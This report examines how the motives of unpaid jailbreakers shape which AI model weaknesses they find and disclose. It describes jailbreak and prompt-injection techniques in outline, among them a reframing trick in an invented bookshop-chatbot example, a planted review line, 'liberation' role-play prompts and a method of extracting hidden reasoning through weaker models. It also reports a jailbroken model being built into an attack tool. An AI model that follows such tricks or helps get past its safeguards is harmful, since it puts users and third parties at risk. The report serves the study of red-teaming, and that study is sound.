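# How the incentives of amateur jailbreaking communities shape which model vulnerabilities get found

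## What amateur jailbreaking is and how a finding reaches a developer

Jailbreaking is getting an AI model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. People do it by typing into ordinary chat windows, and many do it unpaid and under a pseudonym. They share what works on Reddit, Discord and X, where developers read the posts to find vulnerabilities they need to fix.

Amateur jailbreaking took off when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of 28 people active in it, describes screenshots of jailbreaks spreading over Twitter and Reddit, and public accounts of failures appearing within hours of each big company's new model. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) traces the term to the older practice of getting around iPhone restrictions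 to add apps. It also profiles Alex Albert, then a 22-year-old computer science student, whose website Jailbreak Chat let visitors submit jailbreaks and vote on how well they worked. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts and called "democratized red teaming" one reason the company releases its models.

A single jailbreak can now have large consequences. On 12 June 2026, the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. General access to Fable returned on 1 July.

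### The basic terms

One invented example illustrates all of them. A bookshop runs a chatbot that recommends detective novels, and its developer has trained it never to give away an ending.

A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. Suppose a chatbot for a murder mystery is set not to reveal the murderer. It politely refuses when a customer asks who the murderer is. Another customer jailbreaks it by asking it to write the village newspaper's report of the trial, and the report names the murderer.

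Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator (here the bookshop) or its user. It is called indirect prompt injection when the attacker hides the text in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. Suppose a publisher adds a line to a reader's review telling any chatbot that reads it to recommend the publisher's own books. When a customer asks for something set in Venice, the bookshop's chatbot recommends those books instead. The attack harms the customer, who took no part in it.

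The programmer Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection by analogy with an attack on databases. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) uses it only for attacks on applications that combine a developer's trusted text with untrusted text from someone else, and uses jailbreaking for attacks on the model's own safety training. Others use the terms more loosely. Sander Schulhoff, who organised the jailbreaking contest HackAPrompt, admitted on Learn Prompting that he had found no clear definition while writing up the contest and had made one up. Pillar Security points out that two standard catalogues of AI security risks, from OWASP and MITRE, classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. A dataset or contest with "prompt injection" in its title may therefore consist largely of jailbreaks.

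Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone uses them to do harm. The bookshop's staff would be red teaming if they spent the week before launch trying to extract endings. Crowd red-teaming is red teaming by a large, mostly self-selected group outside the developer, whether in a contest, through a bounty or informally. An example would be the shop inviting all its customers to try over a weekend. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six published red-teaming exercises and found no agreement on purpose, method or what to disclose afterwards.

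The attack success rate is the share of either attempts or test requests on which an attack gets the forbidden result. If the newspaper trick gets a model to reveal the endings of 30 novels out of 100, its rate over requests is 30%. If it works 5 times in 50 on one novel, its rate over attempts on that novel is 10%. Small changes of wording can change either rate a lot. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), which Willison summarises, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell reworded attacks that imitate the style of a model's own internal text, removing the style but keeping the meaning. Average success fell from 61% to 10%.

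A universal jailbreak is one method that works across many forbidden requests. Anthropic ranks universal jailbreaks as the most serious kind, above narrow ones, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and minor ones, which unlock only requests that are probably harmless but that the company blocks as a precaution. How hard universal jailbreaks are to find varies by model. The UK's AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. For Fable 5, testers had found none after thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), though the company expected that somebody eventually would.

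### How a weakness in a model differs from a software bug

Very little about how ordinary software bugs are reproduced and fixed applies to language models. If the bookshop's till crashes every time a price contains a comma, a programmer can find the line responsible, correct it, and add a test that will catch the fault if it returns.

A model chooses each next piece of text at random from a set of weighted options, so it can refuse a request once and answer the same request later. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A trick that works 5% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty. It is therefore more useful to ask how often a jailbreak works, and on which requests, than whether it works. In an example Metz gives from 2023,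 a role-play prompt that could get the original ChatGPT model to explain how to pick a lock appeared to work only occasionally on the newer GPT-4.

Attackers also reach the weakness differently, through ordinary language. Inie and colleagues call this the first time that hacking a computer has required no particular knowledge of computing. They cite a study of 92 participants by Yu and colleagues in which people without technical training jailbroke models, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to do better. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* describes research at the Wharton business school which suggests that many of the tactics that persuade people may also work on models. Because attacks can be written in ordinary language, far more people could find weaknesses, and nobody can list all the inputs that need testing.

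To fix the vulnerability, the developer can train the model further or add a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks suspicious ones. A model's tendency to refuse is spread over billions of learned numbers, so there is no single line of code to correct. Both methods shift an imprecise boundary between what is blocked and what is allowed, so they can also block harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

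In the Fable case, Anthropic showed the report behind the export controls to Katie Moussouris, a security expert. She explained that Fable had refused to review code for security flaws but had agreed to repair the same code, and that the researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that test the repairs. In a post that Willison quotes, she argued that no one could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic did train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The result differs somewhat from what Moussouris predicted, because the model itself kept its skill, but Anthropic says the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

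A new version of a model can also resist attacks less well than an older one. In a test of prompt injection that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 without added safeguards stopped 71% of attacks, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 stopped 74%. The gap is small enough to be chance, but the newer model still showed no improvement, whereas a programmer who fixes a bug expects the fix to carry over to later versions. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

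### Who counts as an amateur

In this report, an amateur is someone who attacks models without pay, often anonymously, and chooses their own targets. Albert was an amateur in early 2023, as were most of the Reddit users whose prompts Albert collected.

The line between amateur and professional jailbreaking is blurred. Inie and colleagues interviewed, among others, a distinguished engineer, a penetration tester (someone whom companies pay to break into their systems), an artist, several professors and a person who did inventory at a weed farm. Some worked for Microsoft or Google. The same person may post a jailbreak for fun, enter a contest with prizes and take freelance red-teaming work, all in one year. The label "amateur" therefore fits a search better than a person, and it depends on who chose the target and whether anyone had promised to pay for the result. By this definition, an engineer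 at a large company who tests a rival's chatbot in their free time is doing amateur work, while the Amazon researchers were doing professional work.

Inie and colleagues studied people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and they described themselves as harmless. Someone who plans to use a jailbreak for fraud has no reason to post it or give an interview, so the findings may not apply to malicious users.

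### The four choices

Whether a developer learns of a weakness in a model depends on four choices the searcher makes: which model to attack, which forbidden result to seek, when to stop, and what to do with the finding.

Developers sell families of related models, and a weakness in one can expose another, which complicates the choice of target. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), which Willison also describes, shows how researchers obtained the hidden reasoning of the strongest models by passing it, still encrypted, to weaker models of the same family and jailbreaking those. Jailbreakers can also be wrong about which model they are attacking. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, announced a jailbreak of it. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replies that Fable had not produced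 some of the outputs. That would be an easy mistake, since the product passes sensitive requests to an older model.

Jailbreakers pursue very different goals. Albert got ChatGPT to give directions for building weapons, and also to imitate Hemingway. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, wanted a basketball prediction. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds working under time limits kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, so harder ones may have gone entirely untested. What jailbreakers find can also be of no use to the developer. Many like to extract a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation begins, but Anthropic publishes its own and does not try to prevent such leaks.

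A stopping rule is the result at which a searcher counts an attack as a success and stops looking. Whether Pliny's claim holds also depends on the stopping rule. Pliny counted useful-looking answers on sensitive subjects. Anthropic required an attack to beat its separate classifiers and give real help towards something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack, and it judged that the answers Pliny got contained only general information already in public sources. Both can be right by their own rule. Patience matters as much as the standard of success. If a trick works 5% of the time, a person who gives up after five attempts will miss it about three times in four.

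Disclosure means telling the developer or the public about a weakness. Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish it, report it or keep quiet. Publishing is quick and brings an audience, but it also lets others use the technique, and a public technique gets the highest score for discoverability on Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity. A report can go straight to the developer, sometimes through a bug bounty (a standing offer of money for reports of flaws that meet published rules), or through a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a US centre that passes security flaws on to the companies concerned. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a notice written by Cullen, covers two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' systems and credits one person for each.

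Reported jailbreaks are not always fixed. Some developers reject them as expected model behaviour, and *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found seven companies whose policies mention this ground. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), one researcher complained that a jailbreak still worked with the same prompts after the company had marked it as resolved. Reporting also carries some risk. OpenAI told Metz that it encourages people to push its models' limits, but may ban those who keep trying prompts that violate its policies. Others keep quiet because the find is worth money. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports on a Russian-speaking hacker who built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models.

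A person's reason for jailbreaking, whether amusement, reputation, money or making models safer, may well affect which models they pick, what results they pursue, when they stop and whom they tell.

### One find, from start to finish

Suppose one of the bookshop's customers, Dana, likes puzzles. She attacks the shop's chatbot because it is free and a friend has just posted a funny exchange with it. A rival shop's chatbot has the same weakness, but Dana never tries it because it requires a login. She tries to get the chatbot to reveal the endings of books, since anyone who has read the book can see at once whether the answer is right. She doesn't think to ask for the wholesale prices, which the shop would mind losing far more. On her eleventh attempt, she uses the newspaper trick and the chatbot names the murderer. Dana checks the name against the last chapter, is delighted, and stops, without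 learning how often the trick works or that it would have revealed the prices too. She then posts a screenshot to a forum. She doesn't write to the shop, because its contact page only has a form for returns.

Three days later a clerk happens to see the post. The developer blocks requests for newspaper reports. Customers who want a novel about a journalist now get odd refusals. Requests for a letter home from the murderer's prison cell still get the model to reveal everything.

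Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in town play with chatbots and one in ten tries the bookshop's. Of those 100, 75 try to get endings and 5 try to get wholesale prices. Both are equally hard to get. One searcher in four keeps going long enough to succeed, and one successful searcher in five mentions it where the shop will see it. On average, the shop receives 3.75 reports of leaked endings and 0.25 reports of leaked prices. In nearly four out of five such towns, it never hears about leaked prices and so has no reason to doubt that they are safe.

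## What moves unpaid jailbreakers and what each motive makes them look for

The interview study by Inie and colleagues is still the fullest account of why people jailbreak models in their own time, but it is small and dates from the first weeks of ChatGPT. A later survey of ordinary users and interviews with individual jailbreakers correct it in places, especially on how many people jailbreak a model simply because they want the answer it refused to give.

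### How the interviews worked

The researchers interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 and published the results in PLOS ONE in January 2025. They chose people for what they knew (purposive sampling), starting with those who posted most about breaking models in the busiest Slack, Discord and Twitter groups. They then asked each interviewee who else might have something interesting to tell (snowball sampling). The interviews produced 1,603 minutes of video, a little under an hour per person. After the first interview, the researchers also made a point of asking people to share their screen and attack a model live, because concrete examples made the conversations more productive.

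They analysed the recordings with grounded theory, in which researchers start without a hypothesis, label passages in the transcripts, group the labels, and build an explanation from the groups. They applied 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages and sorted the labels into 16 categories. The method suits an activity that nobody has described yet. It can show that a motive exists but not how common it is, and they mostly avoid giving exact numbers of interviewees. By "most" they mean more than 14 of the 28, by "many" or "several" 7 to 13, by "some" 4 to 6, and by "few" two or three. These words have the same meanings here when they describe the interviewees.

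The interviewees did not agree on a name for what they were doing. Six suggested prompt engineering, four red teaming and two jailbreaking, while others suggested alchemy, spellcasting and scrying. The study uses "red teaming", which makes the activity sound more like testing than it was for most of them.

### What the interviewees wanted

Most of the interviewees attacked models in their own time, mainly for the sake of doing it and not for a reward. Asked about purpose, one replied, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described wondering whether a model would do a particular thing and then losing an hour or two to trial and error.

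People who jailbreak for fun can enjoy a session even when the attack fails. One interviewee asked for a fight scene between Tolkien's Tom Bombadil and Marvel's Drax and didn't get it. The same person then asked for a story in which the two sit in the woods and discuss their inner feelings, and enjoyed that far more. The session didn't settle whether the model would write violence, but the interviewee was happy and had little reason to try again.

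Inie and colleagues also heard about party games in which everyone knows the objective beforehand. The player has to get the model to recommend cannibalism, or to explain how to make methamphetamine, raise the dead, evade tax or turn the whole world into paper clips. One interviewee set such challenges for friends and family. These goals suit a party because anyone can see immediately whether the player has won. None of the eight games in the study involves leaking a stranger's personal data or treating one group of people worse than another, although interviewees named both as real risks. Bias makes a poor game because a single answer seldom reveals it. One interviewee instead looked for it with a grid of groups of people and types of attack, and tried every combination, including many that nobody would try for fun.

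Many interviewees were also worried about harm. One didn't want Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, or anyone else to think the company had its models under control, and saw each jailbreak as proof that it didn't. Several doubted that the outputs that got the most press attention, such as offensive language, were the most harmful. They talked more about misinformation, automated hacking, and how easily an attacker can get into any system that takes instructions in plain language. One pointed out that a rude answer in a private chat hurts nobody, because only the person who asked for it sees it. The same person had explained prompt injection to someone who then tried it on a website that generates illustrated children's stories, and the site began showing beheadings. This concern leads jailbreakers to look beyond private chats, to products whose failures reach other people.

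Many interviewees also mentioned social credit, an extrinsic motivation, meaning one that comes from an outside reward. The interviewers had asked directly about such rewards, so it is unclear how many would have raised it unprompted. One interviewee had posted ChatGPT's version of the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw it. The output probably broke no rule, but audiences reward what they enjoy, whether or not it reveals a weakness in the model. An interviewee with a background in improvised comedy said that publishing a result and playing along with the replies was part of the fun, so status and amusement were hard to separate for this person. Posting also drew little criticism. Only one interviewee recalled being criticised for publicising jailbreaks, and only once.

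Some jailbreakers already did related work for a living, as professional red teamers or as researchers in security and language processing. Others hoped to, including one who called their reason banal: "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

### How long they tried and what counted as success

Most interviewees who were not professionals estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally up to a day if they planned to write an article or blog post about it. Inie and colleagues add that many attacks have no clear stopping rule, and that people stop when the output seems good enough.

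Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt takes two minutes and a technique works once in a hundred attempts. Someone who spends 15 minutes can make seven attempts and has a 7% chance of seeing it work, while someone who spends four hours can make 120 and has a 70% chance. A hundred people with 15 minutes each make 700 attempts between them, but this makes up for their short searches only if they all try the same technique. Short, scattered searches mostly find techniques that work often.

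Hobbyists and professionals also defined success differently. The hobbyists often wanted the model to obey them, and one compared this to summoning a demon and binding it to one's will. The professionals wanted to find failure modes, which are failures a developer can expect to recur. One good answer is enough to show obedience, but establishing a failure mode requires repeating the attack, varying it, and recording the results, including refusals.

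Most interviewees kept no orderly record of their prompts or of the model's answers, and many thought they should. One had notes scattered over several apps, and another called their system "a jumbled mess". When someone without good records posts a jailbreak, the developer may learn the prompt and the best output but not how many attempts failed. Counting the attempts can also mislead. One interviewee described people who regenerate an answer 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and declare the model 12% toxic, although the figure applies only to that prompt.

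Hobbyists' habits can spread to professionals. One interviewee from a professional red team recalled that the team began its work on language models by copying what Twitter users had been doing for months, then built its own tools. If those users had tried only what amused them, the team's first set of techniques would have had the same gaps.

### Who is missing from the interviews

The study includes both amateurs and professionals but omits individual job titles to protect their anonymity. Readers therefore often can't tell whether a remark about motives comes from a hobbyist or a paid professional.

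The conclusion that these jailbreakers mean no harm is partly circular, because the researchers recruited people who shared their work openly and also defined red teaming partly by open sharing. The researchers acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to confess to a crime.

All the evidence on motives is self-reported. People may overreport curiosity and concern because these sound better than wanting attention, and they may not know their own motives. The live demonstrations show how people attack models, but not why. The times per attack are also self-reported, estimated from memory.

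The interviewees also came from a small, close circle. One of them estimated that the active group was no more than about a dozen people on Twitter, who constantly reworked each other's ideas. Asking members of such a circle for more names tends to produce similar people. The researchers stopped when new interviews added little, but that may mean only that this circle had little more to add. Stray was an interviewee before he joined the analysis, and the researchers also thank Simon Willison by name as a participant. These are articulate people who write about models in public, and their reasons for jailbreaking may differ from those of, for example, a teenager who wants a chatbot to swear.

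Only four of the twelve non-male practitioners approached for the paper agreed to an interview. The paper suggests that women may be less drawn to tinkering with technology, but leaves this for others to test. Because the other eight declined, the interviews can't show whether women jailbreak for different reasons than men do.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts on a Reddit forum, found jailbreak prompts or techniques in 3.8% of posts from March 2023 but only 0.4% late in the period. Whether people lost interest or moved to specialised forums, casual experimenters are probably a smaller part of the jailbreaking community now than in early 2023. Some newer interview research covers a different population. The interviewees in *Organization Matters* (2025) are red teamers in industry and at universities.

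### Ordinary users who want an answer

A survey gives a better idea of the people the interviews missed. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024. About 36% used a chatbot at least weekly, and 906 of these users were in the final sample. The researchers avoided the word jailbreaking, since many people do it without calling it that. They asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, and then whether the person had tried to make it do the task anyway.

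Just over a quarter of the regular users had tried jailbreaking. If the sample is representative, that is roughly one UK adult in ten, far more people than the few dozen enthusiasts from whom the interviewees came. These users' reasons were also more mixed than those of the 2022–23 interviewees, who were mostly motivated by fun and curiosity. They could choose more than one reason, and 129 chose exploring the chatbot's limits, 121 entertainment and 120 getting specific information.

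Grosse and Ebert define jailbreaking broadly. Rephrasing a question once after a refusal would count, and most of the people counted this way have probably never seen a jailbreaking forum. The questionnaire also offered only three reasons, one of which the researchers added after volunteers suggested it in a trial run, so it didn't measure status, ideology or money as motives. The equal split between the three reasons doesn't really contradict the interviews, because the questionnaire covers different people, who run into a refusal while doing something else.

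Two respondents added their own reasons. One was writing a book with a chatbot's help and had reached a gory scene. The other knew that the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Both would count as jailbreakers in the survey, but the weakness they ran into was excessive refusal. A developer that reads only dramatic jailbreaks on social media would be unlikely to learn of it.

Nothing in the survey suggests that the interviews would have uncovered a new motive if more women had taken part. About 16% of the women in the sample had tried to get round a refusal, against 32% of the men, and women made up 26% of those who tried. Their reasons didn't differ significantly from the men's, but with only 60 women in this group and three reasons to choose from, the survey could easily have missed a difference.

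### Freeing the models

Some jailbreakers object to the restrictions themselves. The best-known is Pliny the Liberator, whose disputed jailbreak of Fable 5 came up in the previous section. OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o began at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny had posted a jailbreak by 2:29 p.m. VentureBeat interviewed Pliny in writing after the launch.

In one short interview, Pliny gave reasons for jailbreaking that reflected ideology, competitiveness and concern, as well as a financial interest. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," Pliny wrote, and described each new jailbreak as both liberating the AI and a personal victory over well-funded researchers. Pliny hoped to show people that filters are largely futile, and thought that removing a model's "chains" might make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. Pliny also called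 public jailbreaking a service to the companies, and mentioned doing contract work that included some red teaming.

Of these, ideology has the most distinctive effect on what a person looks for. Someone who wants to free a model, rather than get a single recipe from it, needs a jailbreak that works for every request. The notes to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a podcast episode with Pliny and a collaborator called John V, describe universal jailbreaks as central to Pliny's mission. A person with this aim also has a reason to try again after a developer patches a jailbreak. Pliny told VentureBeat that no developer had ever fully patched one of Pliny's jailbreaks, and that a few retries or changed words were enough to revive them. The same article reports that OpenAI patched the GPT-4o prompt. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI blocked the exact wording but left the technique usable,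 which someone who gave up after the patch would not discover.

Ideology affects disclosure even more. Pliny and John V help lead BT6, a group of 28 hackers who vet new members for skill and integrity. According to Latent Space, their rule is that they aren't interested in work if they can't publish the data, and they have turned down corporate jobs. Pliny also sat out a $30,000 bounty from Anthropic. Principle may not have been the only reason, since Pliny and John V also complained of interface bugs, faulty judging and shifting requirements. HackAPrompt's organisers, by contrast, published every submission from the contest's Pliny track.

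Pliny's community began much like the party games. A few friends from Twitter challenged each other to extract the hidden instructions of customised chatbots and invented red-teaming games for one another. The Discord server that grew out of this had 40,000 members by the time of the podcast. Most of them probably don't share Pliny's views on sentient AI, and neither source has evidence of what ordinary members want.

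Jailbreaks are often about freedom, but their wording doesn't settle what motivates the people who write them. Keturakis (2026), in *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, examined examples from two collections that users could rank. Many tell a story in which a company has wronged the model and the user sets it free. In one, a character named after the Khajiit of the Elder Scrolls video games was free and loved by everyone until OpenAI restricted it. Once free, however, the model has to obey the user without question.

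Keturakis doesn't treat these stories as statements of belief, and developers shouldn't either. He argues that they work because models learn from human writing, where rebellion for freedom is a popular plot. Someone who only wants help evading tax can paste in a liberation story without believing it. The text of a jailbreak is evidence of what its author expected to work on the model, but only weak evidence of what the author wanted. Keturakis interviewed nobody, and his remark that people who jailbreak for fun are the largest group rests on another author's work. Actions that require people to give something up are better evidence of ideology, and Pliny's absence from the bounty may be an example.

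### When the hobby becomes a job

Others have since found work through jailbreaking, as the interviewee who wanted to be hired hoped to do. Valen Tagliabue began attacking models in 2023 with a background in psychology. According to HackAPrompt, he won first place and more than $5,000 in its first contest. He later won more than $23,000 in Anthropic's contest to defeat its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters around its models, and was the first to beat all eight challenges. He now works full time as a red-teaming researcher. HackAPrompt tells his story on a page that advertises red teaming as a career, so it shows what winning can lead to rather than what most entrants can expect.

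Joey Melo was already a security tester when the company Pangea launched a contest in March 2025, and he told SecurityWeek that he entered to keep learning about AI. He said he likes to have an objective, and the contest's levels gave him one. If an attempt at a level failed, he did some research and tried again until he could move on to the next. After a month he had won every level. He later completed all 39 challenges in HackAPrompt's second contest. Pangea hired him, and his job became attacking AI models and studying their output (IT Brew, August 2025).

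Melo said he was motivated by the same curiosity that Inie and colleagues had found, but unlike someone experimenting on an idle afternoon, he had a target, a definition of success and a next level to reach, all set by somebody else. At the hypothetical pace of one attempt every two minutes, even 40 hours of work would allow 1,200 attempts, enough for a 70% chance of seeing a technique that works once in a thousand. The contest gave a curious person a reason to keep going. Its levels also determined what he spent the month looking for, and a weakness outside them would have earned him nothing.

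### From motive to finding

In the bookshop chatbot example from the previous section, people's motives affect what they look for and what they do with what they find. Dana, who likes puzzles, gets the chatbot to reveal a novel's ending once and posts a screenshot. A customer who just wants to know the endings finds the same trick, uses it every week and tells nobody, because the shop would then fix it. Someone who thinks no chatbot should keep secrets reworks the trick until it works on every bookshop chatbot in the country, then publishes it. Someone who worries about leaks ignores the novels, tries to extract the wholesale prices and reports the results to the shop. A fifth person waits until the shop offers a prize, then reads the rules before looking for a weakness.

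The table sets out the same reasoning for real jailbreakers. "E" (evidence) means that at least one person who expressed the motive described such behaviour, or that a source documents it. "I" marks an inference from the motive. The evidence often comes from only one or two people, and none of it measures how common the behaviour is.

| Motive | Likely target | Goal | Stopping rule | Disclosure |
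| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curiosity and fun | Whatever model is new and easy to reach (I) | A surprising or funny answer, or a win at a party game (E) | The answer is good enough, usually within an afternoon (E) | Screenshots and ideas passed around in group chats (E) |
| Status | A famous model, soon after its launch (I) | An output that strangers enjoy or find shocking (E) | The result is worth publishing, with up to a day's work for an article (E) | Public, under a name or a well-known pseudonym (E) |
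| Ideology | Every leading model that has restrictions (E) | A universal jailbreak (E) | The model answers freely on many subjects (I) | Public, with the data open to everyone (E) |
| Concern | Products whose failures reach other people (I) | Proof that a safeguard fails (E) | One demonstration that would convince a sceptic (I) | Warnings to the public and to people who build on models (E) |
| Personal use | The chatbot the person already uses (I) | One refused answer, image or scene (E) | The person has the content (I) | None, or a tip to others who want the same thing (I) |
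| Money or a job | The model that a contest or client names (E) | Whatever the contest or client rewards (E) | The person has beaten every level (E) | To whoever pays, or in public if that helps to get hired (I) |

The goals are the best documented, because interviewers asked about them. Researchers have paid much less attention to why people attack one model over another, so four of the six targets are inferences. Pliny's four-hour jailbreak of GPT-4o is consistent with status seekers choosing new and famous models, since a launch brings the biggest audience. But someone who was merely curious, or who wanted to free the model, would have been just as likely to attack it then. It would help to know whether attacks on an older model drop off when its successor comes out, and whose attacks they are.

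Personal use has the least evidence behind it, although the survey suggests that it is among the most common motives. Adult content is an obvious example, but neither the interviews nor the survey covered it specifically. VentureBeat reported that Pliny's Discord server had a channel for such material, but its example was pictures of Taylor Swift drinking alcohol, which break a rule about public figures but aren't pornographic. There is still a fairly strong case that personal use discourages disclosure. People who rely on a jailbreak lose it when the developer finds out, so they have a reason to share it only where developers are less likely to read. In *PrompTrend* (2025), a project that collects jailbreaks from online communities, 42.9% of the jailbreaks first appeared on Discord, where much of the conversation happens in separate servers. That fits with people sharing among themselves,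 but it doesn't show their motives, and the collection couldn't include jailbreaks that never left a private chat.

Volunteers who are concerned about AI safety may search thoroughly or very briefly, depending on what they want to learn or prove. Someone who wants to show that OpenAI doesn't have its models under control needs only one striking failure, and can stop as early as someone who is playing a game. But finding out which groups of people a model treats unfairly requires testing every group. Both kinds of volunteer would say they want AI to be safer, so a developer who knows only that a volunteer cares about safety can't tell much about how thoroughly the volunteer searched.

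Most searches for jailbreaks have more than one motive, and those motives can favor different next steps. Melo entered a contest to learn and came out with a job, and nothing in his account suggests that learning and finding work ever conflicted. Pliny likes to win, does paid red teaming and wants the data open to everyone. Anthropic's $30,000 bounty offered him a chance to win and be paid, but it conflicted with his wish for open data, which appears to have determined his response.

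## How jailbreakers compare with earlier hackers

Asking jailbreakers what they want is easier than finding out how their motives affect what they look for. Researchers have studied other hackers for much longer, and their findings can be used to test some guesses about that effect. But "hacker" covers very different people, including programmers who write free software for pleasure, people who broke into phone networks, and hobbyists who removed Apple's restrictions on the iPhone, and only some of them looked for security flaws.

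### Cleverness in front of an audience

The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman's book *Coding Freedom* is mainly about hackers who write free software, which anyone may copy and change. It is based on fieldwork she began in 2000, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area, joining in hackers' daily life and gatherings over several years, according to Kubitschko's (2014) review. Her portrait of a typical hacker's life draws on 70 interviews (The Society Pages).

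In *Coding Freedom*, Coleman argues that hackers value cleverness for its own sake and must keep proving it to their peers. She traces this to a tension between relying on other people's code for nearly everything they make and believing that individuals should be judged on merit. Each hacker therefore needs a way to stand out. Her first example is one line of Perl code that counts the asterisks in a variable called "sky", a pun on counting the stars in the sky. A conventional version takes several lines and lacks the pun.

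If jailbreakers earn credit in the same way, they will probably look for new methods and surprising results. They will probably put much less effort into repeating a known attack to measure how often it works, or trying it on every product that might share the weakness. Inie and colleagues found that jailbreakers kept poor records, which fits this prediction. But Coleman didn't study how people choose which flaws to look for, so the prediction goes further than her evidence.

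Free software hackers enjoy jokes in a program's manual but still expect it to be accurate. Coleman quotes the manual for the email program Mutt, which gives its list of bugs as "None. Mutts have fleas, not bugs." and then lists the faults under "Fleas". Amateur jailbreaking lacks this safeguard, because someone who posts a funny jailbreak has no manual to write and few readers will ask how many attempts failed.

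### Different ideas about what to share

In *Hacker Practice*, Coleman and Golub (2008) reject the idea of a single hacker ethic. They use fieldwork and well-known historical cases to describe three overlapping moral traditions.

Hackers in the first tradition defend privacy with encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann was finishing PGP, a program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption, when he heard that the US Senate might ban such tools. He quickly released it, hoping it would become too popular to outlaw. The second tradition is free software. Its founder, Richard Stallman, wrote a licence that lets people share a program as long as they pass on the same freedom to others. The third is the underground, whose members enjoy getting past barriers whether or not doing so is useful. They trade what they find in closed groups, and a newcomer needs a member to vouch for them.

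All three traditions attract people who like outwitting a system, but they have very different rules about disclosure. Knowing that a jailbreaker enjoys the puzzle therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether the developer will hear of the solution. People also move between traditions, and Coleman and Golub compare hackers to speakers of several languages who switch between them. Pliny the Liberator's group BT6 vets newcomers as an underground group would, but it turns down work if it can't publish the data, which is closer to the free software tradition.

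Jailbreaking most resembles social engineering, the underground hacking practice of tricking people into handing over information. It takes more skill at talking than at programming. Underground hackers also expected every barrier they broke to return in some form, and saw the contest as permanent. The same attitude would lead some jailbreakers to return after each patch, as Pliny claims to do. Coleman and Golub chose famous cases, so they can't show how common such persistence is.

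### Why so many hackers attacked Microsoft

The clearest evidence that reputation affects targets comes from the 1990s. *Wearing Many Hats*, by Goerzen and Coleman, uses dozens of interviews and archival records to trace how underground hackers became paid security experts. An abridged version, *From subversives to CEOs*, gives a central place to Bugtraq, a public mailing list about security flaws that Scott Chasin founded in November 1993.

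Until then, people who found a flaw often sent it to CERT at Carnegie Mellon University, which issued warnings that left out details attackers could use. Bugtraq published the full details immediately. Supporters of this "full disclosure" said it let administrators protect their systems and forced companies to act. Opponents said it armed attackers and amounted to extortion. Publishing flaws also built hackers' reputations. As security jobs appeared, some hackers gave up their pseudonyms, and one told Goerzen and Coleman that he wanted to take credit for his past work.

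Hackers criticised many companies but singled out Microsoft. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free software developer, released a tool that let anyone with administrator access extract scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft was selling as a safer alternative to Unix. Microsoft replied that this was not a security flaw. The attacks grew more theatrical, and a group called the Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice, which let people take over Windows machines with little effort. By 2002 Bill Gates had made security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft was hiring hackers.

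Microsoft was famous, and it also gave hackers something to disprove by boasting about its security and dismissing people who found problems. An AI developer that advertises strong safeguards, or rejects jailbreak reports as expected behaviour, should therefore attract more public attacks than an equally vulnerable rival that does neither. Hackers who wanted a reputation also favoured flaws they could demonstrate well. The group L0pht promised to make "the theoretical practical", and a tool that cracks passwords in front of a journalist does that better than a long technical argument.

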